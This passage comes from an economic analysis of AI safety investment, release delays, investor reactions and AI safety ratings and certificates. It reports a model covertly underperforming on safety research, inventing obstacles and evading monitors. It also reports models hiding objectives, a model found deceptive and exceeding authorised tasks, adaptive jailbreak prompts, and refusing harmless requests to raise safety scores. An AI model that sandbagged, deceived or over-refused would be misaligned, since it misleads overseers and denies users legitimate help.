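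Before Anthropic's estimate, the best-known figure came from OpenAI, which pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, that amount would be only 1.25% of what it had four years later. Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024, just after OpenAI dissolved the team responsible, that the team had never come close to getting its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. This report is two years old, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI spends now, but it does show how easily a company can break a promise that outsiders can't monitor.

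Gan also mentions a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% isn't directly comparable because it is a share of compute, not of the whole budget. In the example with 1,000 researchers, safety would take about 20% of the salaries and 6% of the compute, so its share of the whole budget would be between the two.

### How much would be enough?

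In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates what society as a whole should spend. He starts from the roughly $10 million value that American government agencies put on preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. He also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

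In outline, people with income y choose the amount x to spend on safety that maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × V

Here u is the satisfaction they get from the income they have left, p(x) is the chance that AI kills them if they spend x, and V is the value of the rest of their lives. They should keep spending as long as another dollar per person reduces the risk enough to be worth a dollar. If a life is worth $10 million, that dollar must reduce the risk by at least one in ten million.

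The answer depends on how large the risk is, how much of it anyone can remove, and how much safety each dollar buys. The table shows this using a simplified version of the model with invented inputs. In this example, people earn $90,000 a year and face the danger for ten years. Half of the risk cannot be removed, and the second column gives the total cost per person of halving the rest. Each further halving costs the same again.

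| Risk of death over ten years | Cost per person of each halving | Best share of income to spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7,000 | 1.8% |
| 10% | $7,000 | 4.4% |
| 0.1% | $7,000 | Nothing |
| 1% | $14,000 | 2.0% |
| 1% | $70,000 | Nothing |

People should spend slightly more on safety work if it costs twice as much, because it is still worth doing, but they should spend nothing if it costs ten times as much. A large risk therefore justifies a large budget only if the spending would reduce the risk enough to be worth the money.

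*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives Jones's minimum for safety spending as 1% of GDP a year. Even that would be about $300 billion for the United States, more than four times Anthropic's annualised revenue in July 2026. Developers couldn't pay this by themselves, and the judgment-proof problem gives them no reason to try. Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

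*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives an even higher figure, finding that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate the risk of disaster, even using Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates. This result comes from a model where AI could raise economic growth to 30% a year. The paper concludes that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But 10% is the value of removing the risk completely. It doesn't follow that spending 10% would remove it, or that the next billion dollars would do much good.

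Gan models how a single developer should divide its compute. In the starting scenario, half goes to capability research, 45% to serving customers and 5% to safety. The safety share is close to what Anthropic's estimate implies. One frontier developer's accounts show that about three quarters of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving customers, and 6% of that is 4.5% of the total.

In the model, AI grows more dangerous as it becomes more capable over 18 months, and safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. The chance of catastrophe is

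1 − e^(−H)

where H is the danger added up over the whole period. Gan sets H at about 1.39, so that the chance is 75% if the developer carries on as before. The other three rules in the table cost customers equally much.

| How the developer uses its compute | Capability | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | None |
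| Takes compute from customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | None |
| Takes it from customers, mostly early on | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% | None |
| Takes it from capability research | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |

Early spending works better because what researchers learn in the first few months protects people for the rest of the period. Taking compute from capability research also slows the arrival of dangerous models, which gives safety researchers more time. Whether that is better than taking it from customers depends on whether the developer can use the research chips to serve customers once its capability research is finished. The last row assumes it can't. If it can, customers lose more from a delay, and the best rule with constant shares takes all the extra safety compute from customers.

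The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents it as a scenario, not an estimate. If the starting chance is 25%, early spending reduces it to 14%, so it removes about half of the danger from either starting point. But that result depends on Gan's assumption about how much safety research can achieve, which nobody has measured. The model gives a good reason to spend early, but a weaker one for choosing 15% over 5%.

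### Work that shows results soon

A bigger safety budget also does less good if most of it goes to work whose results are easy to see. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewards for measurable work draw people away from work that is harder to measure. This could happen within safety research as well as between safety and capability research.

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, announced that it would concentrate on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. The team had previously aimed to explain neural networks completely. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that this has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is going well. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

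The team may be giving up some of the research that the public needs most. A full explanation of a model could reveal hidden misalignment that no test had triggered, but customers are unlikely to pay for the years of work it would take. Still, people who cared only about preventing a catastrophe might make the same choice. If very dangerous models could arrive within two years, a method that takes five years to develop may be too late. The tools that already work may also improve faster if more people use them. The change shows that visible progress affects which research gets done, but it doesn't show that the company has chosen badly. Universities and charities could take over some of the longer projects if developers gave them enough access to models.

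AI is changing the mix of research, because it helps most where a computer can check the results. An AI agent can try hundreds of ideas overnight if a program scores each one, but it makes slower progress if a person has to read and interpret every result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which models try to reproduce the findings of existing papers from their code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had more or less mastered it.

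Some safety research has this kind of score too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open-ended safety problem and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share what they found. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97% of a gap in performance in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. This is impressive evidence that AI can speed up safety research, but it comes from a problem with a clear measure of progress.

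Now suppose a computer can check the results of 80% of capability work but only 40% of safety work, and that AI does the checkable part ten times as fast. A capability project that used to take 100 days would take 20 + 8, or 28 days. A safety project of the same length would take 60 + 4, or 64 days. Capability research would become 3.6 times as fast and safety research only 1.6 times as fast, without the developer moving any money between them. Within safety, work on blocking known jailbreaks would speed up far more than work on whether a model has hidden aims.

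There is some evidence of such a speed-up in capability research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the change. Outsiders can't check all of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR didn't measure whether safety research had fallen behind.

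Anthropic's compute figures might help to answer that, but news reports disagree about what the 12% figure measures. IT之家 says safety took about 12% of the compute Anthropic used for AI-driven research, twice safety's share of all research compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says AI-driven research took 12% of all research compute. If IT之家 is right, Anthropic is directing its AI researchers towards safety more than the example assumes. Any developer could do the same, and could also move people from work that AI has taken over to questions that only people can judge.

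How well AI models help with safety research matters too. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it presented the work as capability research. The model didn't report doing worse. The older GPT-5.6 Sol performed almost the same under both descriptions.

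The weaker work was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved, for example, teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The difference grew during reinforcement learning, but the company couldn't find the exact cause. OpenAI might be able to correct the fault in later models, and one model's behaviour doesn't establish a general rule.

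Still, OpenAI could measure the difference only because the tasks had graded answers, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. If a model does poor work on a safety question that has no clear answer, researchers may conclude the question is hard. They could then abandon a promising idea, or think they had tested a safeguard properly when they hadn't. AI would then widen the gap between safety and capability even if a developer gave both the same budget.

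### Delays are spending too

Compute figures leave out the business a developer loses by delaying a release, one of the largest costs of safety. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

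This suggests that developers don't always put speed first, since OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and was competing closely with Anthropic. But the tests reportedly found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Customers would object to both, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. The decision would be better evidence of concern for the public if the model's only fault had been giving strangers too much help with weapons. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it held the model back only briefly.

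On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of its own, putting off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

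The delay is about as long as the one in the last row of Gan's table, though Gan's developer also nearly triples its safety compute. The value of Anthropic's delay depends on how the company uses the time. Stronger protection for the weights helps the public, because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. It also protects an asset that was expensive for Anthropic to build. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company's share prospectus linked the delay to theft. Time spent on alignment is harder to explain by self-interest, though customers benefit from alignment too.

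Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, no longer thinks that spending on safety is enough and argues that developers must also slow their capability research so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On this view, a developer could double its safety budget and its safety work could still fall behind if its models improved even faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate" and says that the company sometimes, but not always, accepts short-term costs for safety.

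AI companies are most likely to underinvest in safety work when the benefits go to other people and progress is hard to see. The evidence fits this pattern better than a general shortage of money. Developers have good reasons to fix agents that exceed their instructions and to stop thieves from stealing models, and they have recently delayed products to do so. They have much less reason to pay for a complete explanation of how models work, or for research that mainly makes rivals' models safer. If the risks are anywhere near as large as Jones assumes, and research can reduce them at a reasonable cost, the shortfall in this work is probably large. But nobody has published spending by type of safety work, so these conclusions are inferred from incentives and a few company decisions.

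### What investors hear

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, devoted about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company warned that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure their alignment. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst incidents.

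The prospectus also warns that safety measures may slow Anthropic's progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that this obligation could lead some investors to value the shares less.

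Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list is weak evidence of how much they will spend on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. But he also says the founders will keep control through a special share. Ordinary shareholders may therefore find it hard to force the company to spend less on safety, though the founders and staff also own shares and gain when the price rises.

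These warnings didn't put investors off. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Buyers may have trusted the company's safeguards or cared only about its growth. An investor who expects AI to be both dangerous and very profitable could also buy the shares, because refusing to would do almost nothing to reduce the danger.

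Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November, the day it announced the training delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, connects the rise with the announcement. If Nolan is right, investors don't always punish a developer for slowing down, and some may reward it.

But the connection is uncertain. 金融界's *AI竞速“踩刹车”！Anthropic、OpenAI掌门人齐发声* (2026) says the shares closed more than 15% higher, and that the market was also expecting Anthropic to announce a finding that would challenge a widely used encryption standard. That would be evidence of the company's capability, not its safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) gives a smaller rise, to what it calls a closing price of $102.32, but it was published more than two hours before the New York market closed. The shares opened at $96.63, so by these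 figures they had risen about 5% by the first trade of the day and gained the rest afterwards. This timing doesn't show which news investors were reacting to.

Economists usually try to separate the effect of an announcement from everything else by calculating an abnormal return:

R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return that day and M is the return of the whole market. Researchers usually estimate α and β from several months of past returns. If a share typically moves twice as much as the market and the market rises 2%, a 4% rise is normal and only movement beyond that needs explaining. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to establish how they normally moved. Even with several months of prices, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of other news about Anthropic on the same day.

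Investors could also have welcomed the delay for reasons unrelated to the public's safety. They may have worried about thieves copying the model, or expected Amodei's proposed laws to burden rivals more than Anthropic. The evidence would be more convincing if share prices reacted similarly to several delays at different companies, on days without other important news. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra can't add to that evidence, because OpenAI has postponed its listing and doesn't yet have a public share price.

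## Would ratings, labels and certificates help buyers?

Customers and investors could judge AI safety more easily if somebody they trusted did the testing and published a simple result. Diners use hygiene grades because few of them can inspect a restaurant's kitchen. Several organisations now grade or certify AI companies and products. But ratings in other industries have sometimes misled buyers or hurt the people they were meant to protect.

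### Choosing from ten AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* simulated a market that contained some bad AI systems. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, and they earned a small bonus for a correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15% of the time. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

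Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group, and the researchers didn't tell participants how many. Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others saw a label with each system's accuracy in tests. Every good system had a high accuracy label, but so did a third of the lemons, much as an AI model can do well on benchmarks and badly in use. Another group, with nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good system with certainty.

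Even an imperfect label contains useful information. If a share λ of the systems are lemons, the chance that a system with a high accuracy label is good is

(1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λ/3)

This is 87.5% with three lemons, 67% with six and 25% with nine. The table's third and fourth columns follow from the design of the experiment. The last column gives the results relative to those of participants who saw only names.

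| Lemons among the ten | What participants saw | Accuracy of a system chosen at random | Accuracy if they used the information well | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accuracy label | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | Accuracy label | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | Accuracy label | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (possibly chance) |
| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | 23% | 90% | 3.0 |

Accuracy labels helped people choose better systems but didn't make them use AI more often. With or without labels, participants handed over about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. The benefit of the labels offset an increase from three lemons to six. But with nine lemons, people would have done better to ignore the AI systems, because even those with high accuracy labels were usually wrong.

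Experience was a poor substitute for labels. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was correct, yet their estimates of the number of lemons hardly improved. They overestimated the number when there were three lemons and underestimated it when there were six or nine. AI customers often get much less feedback than these participants did.

Complete information didn't lead to ideal choices either. Participants who could identify a system that was right 90% of the time used it for only 58% of decisions, and got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. They may have been overconfident or preferred to stay in control.

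The experiment is good evidence that people can use a simple, imperfect label. But the labels were honest, every system had one, and the sellers were simulated, so they couldn't try to improve their labels. The lemons also harmed only the people who chose them. We have to look at other industries to see what happens when real sellers respond to a rating.

### Restaurants, surgeons and websites

In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurant windows, showing the A, B or C grade from the county's hygiene inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared restaurants before and after the change. Hygiene scores improved and customers began to respond to them. Where the cards were compulsory, revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also compared Los Angeles with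 the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and concluded that the cards had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

The result on illness hasn't held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used more hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before the cards arrived. If an outbreak raises a county's cases from 100 to 125 just before a reform, the return to 100 looks like a 20% improvement. Other counties in southern California showed the same apparent benefit, although none had changed its grading.

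This re-analysis concerned illness, so it doesn't refute the finding that diners and restaurants respond to grades. But it suggests that accident counts could be a misleading way to judge an AI rating. If somebody had launched a rating just after the break-ins of July 2026, there would probably have been fewer incidents over the next few months whether or not the rating had any effect.

Report cards for heart surgery had worse effects. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these states with those elsewhere, before and after publication began. The study included heart attack patients who never had an operation, because a surgeon can improve a published death rate by turning away the sickest people.

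Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients. For 80 of them, the risk of dying from the operation is 2%. The other 20 are very ill, with a 15% risk of dying if they have the operation and a 30% risk if they don't. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 4.6 patients die on average. If the surgeon refuses the 20 sickest, the published death rate falls from 4.6% to 2%, but the average number of deaths among all 100 patients rises to 7.6.

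The states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but a doctor can notice things about a patient that the adjustment leaves out. Dranove and colleagues found that providers avoided sicker patients. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall they raised costs and worsened patients' health, especially among the sickest, at least in the short run.

An AI developer can similarly improve some safety scores by making its model refuse more requests. A biologist with a harmless question then gets no answer, like the patient whom no surgeon will accept.

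Trust seals for websites failed for a different reason. TRUSTe sold seals meant to reassure visitors about a site's privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) checked popular websites against independent safety tests. Among sites with the TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites, so the seal should have made visitors slightly more suspicious.

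Dishonest sites had a lot to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe checked too little to keep them out. A competing seal from the Better Business Bureau had somewhat stricter requirements and appeared more reliable. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised.

The hygiene grades had advantages that the surgical death rates or the trust seals lacked. County inspectors graded restaurants whether or not the owners wanted a grade, so a dirty restaurant couldn't opt out or choose a lenient inspector. The obvious way to earn a better grade was to clean the kitchen, whereas a surgeon could lower a death rate by refusing high-risk patients. The grades distinguished good restaurants from bad ones, and diners saw them at the door, just before deciding where to eat.

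### What the AI ratings cover

Four of the main ratings and certificates for AI assess different things. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies. AILuminate, from the industry association MLCommons, grades chatbots. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents.

| | AI Safety Index | AILuminate | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
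|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | A company's safety practices | A chatbot, including any filters | A company's procedures | An agent, and the controls around it |
| Who decides the result | Seven outside experts | Specialised AI models, with some human checks | A certification body | AIUC, a startup, using its own tests and an auditor's report |
| Who pays | A non-profit | An industry association and its sponsors | The company seeking the certificate | The company seeking the certificate |
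| Results | C+ to F | Very Good to Poor | Certified or not | Certified or not |
| What a buyer learns | How seriously a company seems to take safety | How often a chatbot gives harmful answers to simple requests | Whether a company has a system for managing AI risks | Whether an agent has passed tests for risks such as prompt injection |

A buyer could need several ratings, labels or certificates, because a good result from one is not evidence about everything the others cover. For example, a well-run company can sell an agent that attackers easily hijack, and a chatbot that refuses to explain bomb-making may still delete a customer's files.

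### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published the latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven volunteer experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They worked mainly from public documents, but also used a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. The table includes three of the areas: how well a company tests for dangers, what harms its systems may already cause, and how it plans to control far more capable AI.

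| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F |
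| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The highest possible score is 4.3, and small differences decide some grades. Anthropic missed the 2.7 required for a B− by 0.04, and OpenAI missed the 2.3 required for a C+ by 0.02, although one passage of the index describes OpenAI's grade as a C+.

The index has two of the advantages of hygiene grades. Companies can't opt out, and their grades vary widely. A buyer could reasonably ask more questions before using a model from a company with an F than from one with a C+. But the three leading developers all got a C+ for risk assessment, so a bank choosing between them would learn little about which one tests its models best.

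The overall grade could also mislead a customer who cares mainly about the product. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but both Chinese companies scored higher in the current harms category, which includes benchmark results, privacy and past incidents. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores don't certify how safe a particular model is in practice.

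Some ways of improving a grade would do little to make a model safer. The information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's survey, signed voluntary commitments, and endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Suppose xAI raised its grade in this area from a D to a B by becoming more open, without changing any model. That would add two points in one of six areas, or 0.33 to its overall score, enough to turn its F into a D−. More openness would still help outsiders notice problems, but a customer might take the better grade to mean that xAI's models had become safer.

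County inspectors could check kitchens in person, but the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely publishes little about them.

Each expert also decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. A grade of C could mean that every expert thought the company was mediocre, or that half thought it was good and half thought it was nearly hopeless. Buyers can't tell which, though they should have more confidence in the grade if the experts agreed.

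The grades also become outdated. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the July break-ins and released their current models. On 2 December, the institute's list of recent projects still included the summer edition and no newer one.

The index is also aimed at the AI companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute hopes that comparing them publicly will create "reputational pressure" to offset the commercial rewards for neglecting safety. Results so far are mixed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but xAI stopped answering the survey and fell from fourth to seventh. The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening promises to pause, yet Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+. A company can therefore retreat from an important promise without getting a lower grade.

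### Grading the chatbots

AILuminate comes closer to a direct safety inspection. Its official test uses 12,000 secret prompts in each language, covering 12 kinds of danger such as violent crime, self-harm, weapons and bad medical advice. A set of specialised AI models decides which answers break the rules, and people check a small percentage of those decisions.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems, all from 2024. Four, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's small Gemma 2, were graded Very Good. Eight, including GPT-4o, were Good, two were Fair, and one was Poor. None was Excellent, which requires fewer than one harmful answer in 1,000.

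Every grade except Excellent is relative to a reference that combines the results of two of the safest small open models. A system is Good if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many harmful answers as the reference, Very Good if it gives fewer than that, Fair if it gives more, and Poor if it gives over three times as many as the reference.

Suppose the reference gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts. A chatbot with a rate of 0.9% is then graded Very Good. If safer small models appear and the reference falls to 0.5%, the same chatbot is graded only Fair. The changing reference encourages developers to keep improving, but a customer who compares an old grade with a new one could easily misunderstand what changed.

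Differences between neighbouring grades can also be unreliable. Mistakes by the AI models that judge the answers matter more than luck in choosing the prompts, which should have only a small effect on the overall result because there are 12,000 of them. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judges are much more likely to call a safe answer unsafe than the reverse, and that the range of uncertainty for one system can cover several grades. Twelve of the 15 systems were graded Good or Very Good, so the test is better at identifying weak systems than at ranking strong ones.

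Some of the results are useful to buyers. Two Mistral models were rated Fair on their own and Good when they ran with a filter that checked their answers, so a company that downloads one has reason to install the filter too. The small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 were both rated Good, and the small Gemma 2 beat GPT-4o. This suggests that AILuminate doesn't simply reward capability, unlike some safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues found do.

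A chatbot could get a good safety score by refusing every question, since it would then give no harmful answers, but nobody would want to use it. MLCommons discourages anything that raises the score without making a system correspondingly safer, such as training a chatbot to refuse all questions on the tested topics, and it can exclude developers who do this. It also requires a developer that advertises a grade to sell the same system that it submitted. Publishing a second score for how often a chatbot refuses harmless requests would let customers spot the shortcut themselves, whereas these rules depend on enforcement.

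AILuminate is more independent than a developer's own system card, but not completely independent. Engineers from Google, Meta and Nvidia helped develop it. For the first results, MLCommons chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest, and it let companies that sponsored the work choose whether to be included. A sponsor outside those four could therefore stay out if it expected a bad grade.

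AILuminate's greatest weakness for a buyer in late 2026 is its narrow scope. The main test sends one prompt and judges one answer. It doesn't cover long conversations or agents that can send emails or make payments. Its prompts represent ordinary users who have bad intentions or are vulnerable, not determined experts.

Attackers can use prompts that work much better than the standard ones. In an exploratory study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval automatically adjusted its prompts to suit the model it was attacking. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good in normal use, but every model became less safe when testers tried jailbreaks.

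MLCommons has drafted a separate jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much less safe a model becomes under attack. Researchers can use it to study the problem. It would also be very useful to customers, but they can't yet use it to choose a product because it covers only models that anyone can download, and MLCommons doesn't name them in the results.

MLCommons (2026) announced plans in February for a simple risk label that companies could use when buying AI, with support from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers could practise before taking an official test, which might help them fix real faults but might also lead them to train their models for the test. The label will need to cover models that people are buying now, because a grade for GPT-4o is of little use to someone choosing between GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2.

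### Certifying procedures and agents

A company that earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has shown an auditor that it has a system for managing AI. The auditors come from certification bodies, which answer to accreditation bodies. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in September the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand approved a fourth certification body. A separate standard sets rules on the auditors' competence and conflicts of interest (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). TRUSTe's customers had no comparable protection against a careless certifier.

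These safeguards make the certificate more credible, but it still isn't a test of AI models. MLCommons, which has a competing product to promote, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risks are acceptable. Suppose one company tolerates one data leak in every 1,000 tasks and another tolerates one in every million. Both may be able to earn the certificate if they assess the risk, assign someone to manage it and follow their procedures. A customer can't tell from the certificates which company's agent is safer.

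Procedures still matter because they can help catch failures that no test anticipates. For eleven months, Anthropic failed to notice that its biological filters weren't running on its contractors' conversations. A good system for checking safeguards might have found the fault sooner. But a buyer would need the audit's details to know whether anyone had checked for that kind of fault.

AIUC-1 covers more of what buyers of AI agents want to know. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025, with more than 50 requirements in areas such as security, reliability and privacy. Companies must pass an annual review, and AIUC attacks their agents every three months to look for weaknesses. Intercom, one of the first companies to earn the certificate, says the tests cover more than a thousand scenarios.

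A thousand scenarios is far more than most customers would try. But even an agent that passed them all could fail about three times in 1,000 tasks, so the tests are better at finding common weaknesses than rare ones.

Testing every three months suits a product that changes often, but Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Customers should therefore ask for the latest quarterly results and check which agent, model version and software tools they cover.

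Suppliers decide which of their agents to certify, so in theory they could choose one that does very little and is easy to certify. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. That would be a much better use of the scheme, but a buyer would need to check whether a particular supplier has done it.

Conflicts of interest are harder for a buyer to check. AIUC writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, approves the auditors and issues the certificates. Its staff also help applicants find and fix their weaknesses in a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. A supplier chooses its own auditor, who may hope to be rehired next year. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, were paid by issuers and gave their investments inflated ratings.

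AIUC also sells insurance for agents, and its founders argue that it would lose money by certifying bad ones. That is a better incentive than TRUSTe had, at least for harms that the insurance covers. But AIUC would still have little reason to worry about harm to strangers that nobody could trace to the agent.

AIUC-1 is gaining support from other organisations. Since June 2026 companies have been able to show the certificate in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, which also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. This makes the certificate easier for buyers to find. The alliance acknowledges that it also contributed to the AIUC-1 standard (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), so its support isn't fully independent. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA, the main American accountants' body, became a partner in a certification scheme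 with AIUC in October. Accountants have long experience of auditing, but customers will still need to know how well the agents performed.

Certificates are also available to companies that the AI Safety Index doesn't cover. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that agents from BlackLine, a supplier of financial software, earned the certificate in November. A bank that buys an agent from BlackLine is unlikely to learn much about it from a grade for OpenAI or Anthropic. A certificate could also help a small supplier compete with a famous one, since buyers who can't verify safety claims tend to prefer established names.

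### If sellers can stay silent

ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 are voluntary, which might not matter if buyers drew the right conclusion from a missing certificate. Suppose five products have safety levels from one to five, and buyers assume that any product without a published result has the average level of all such products. The maker of the safest product publishes its result so that buyers don't assume it is a three. The average of the remaining four is now 2.5, so the maker of the next safest publishes too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the least safe product has no published result, and buyers can infer its level.

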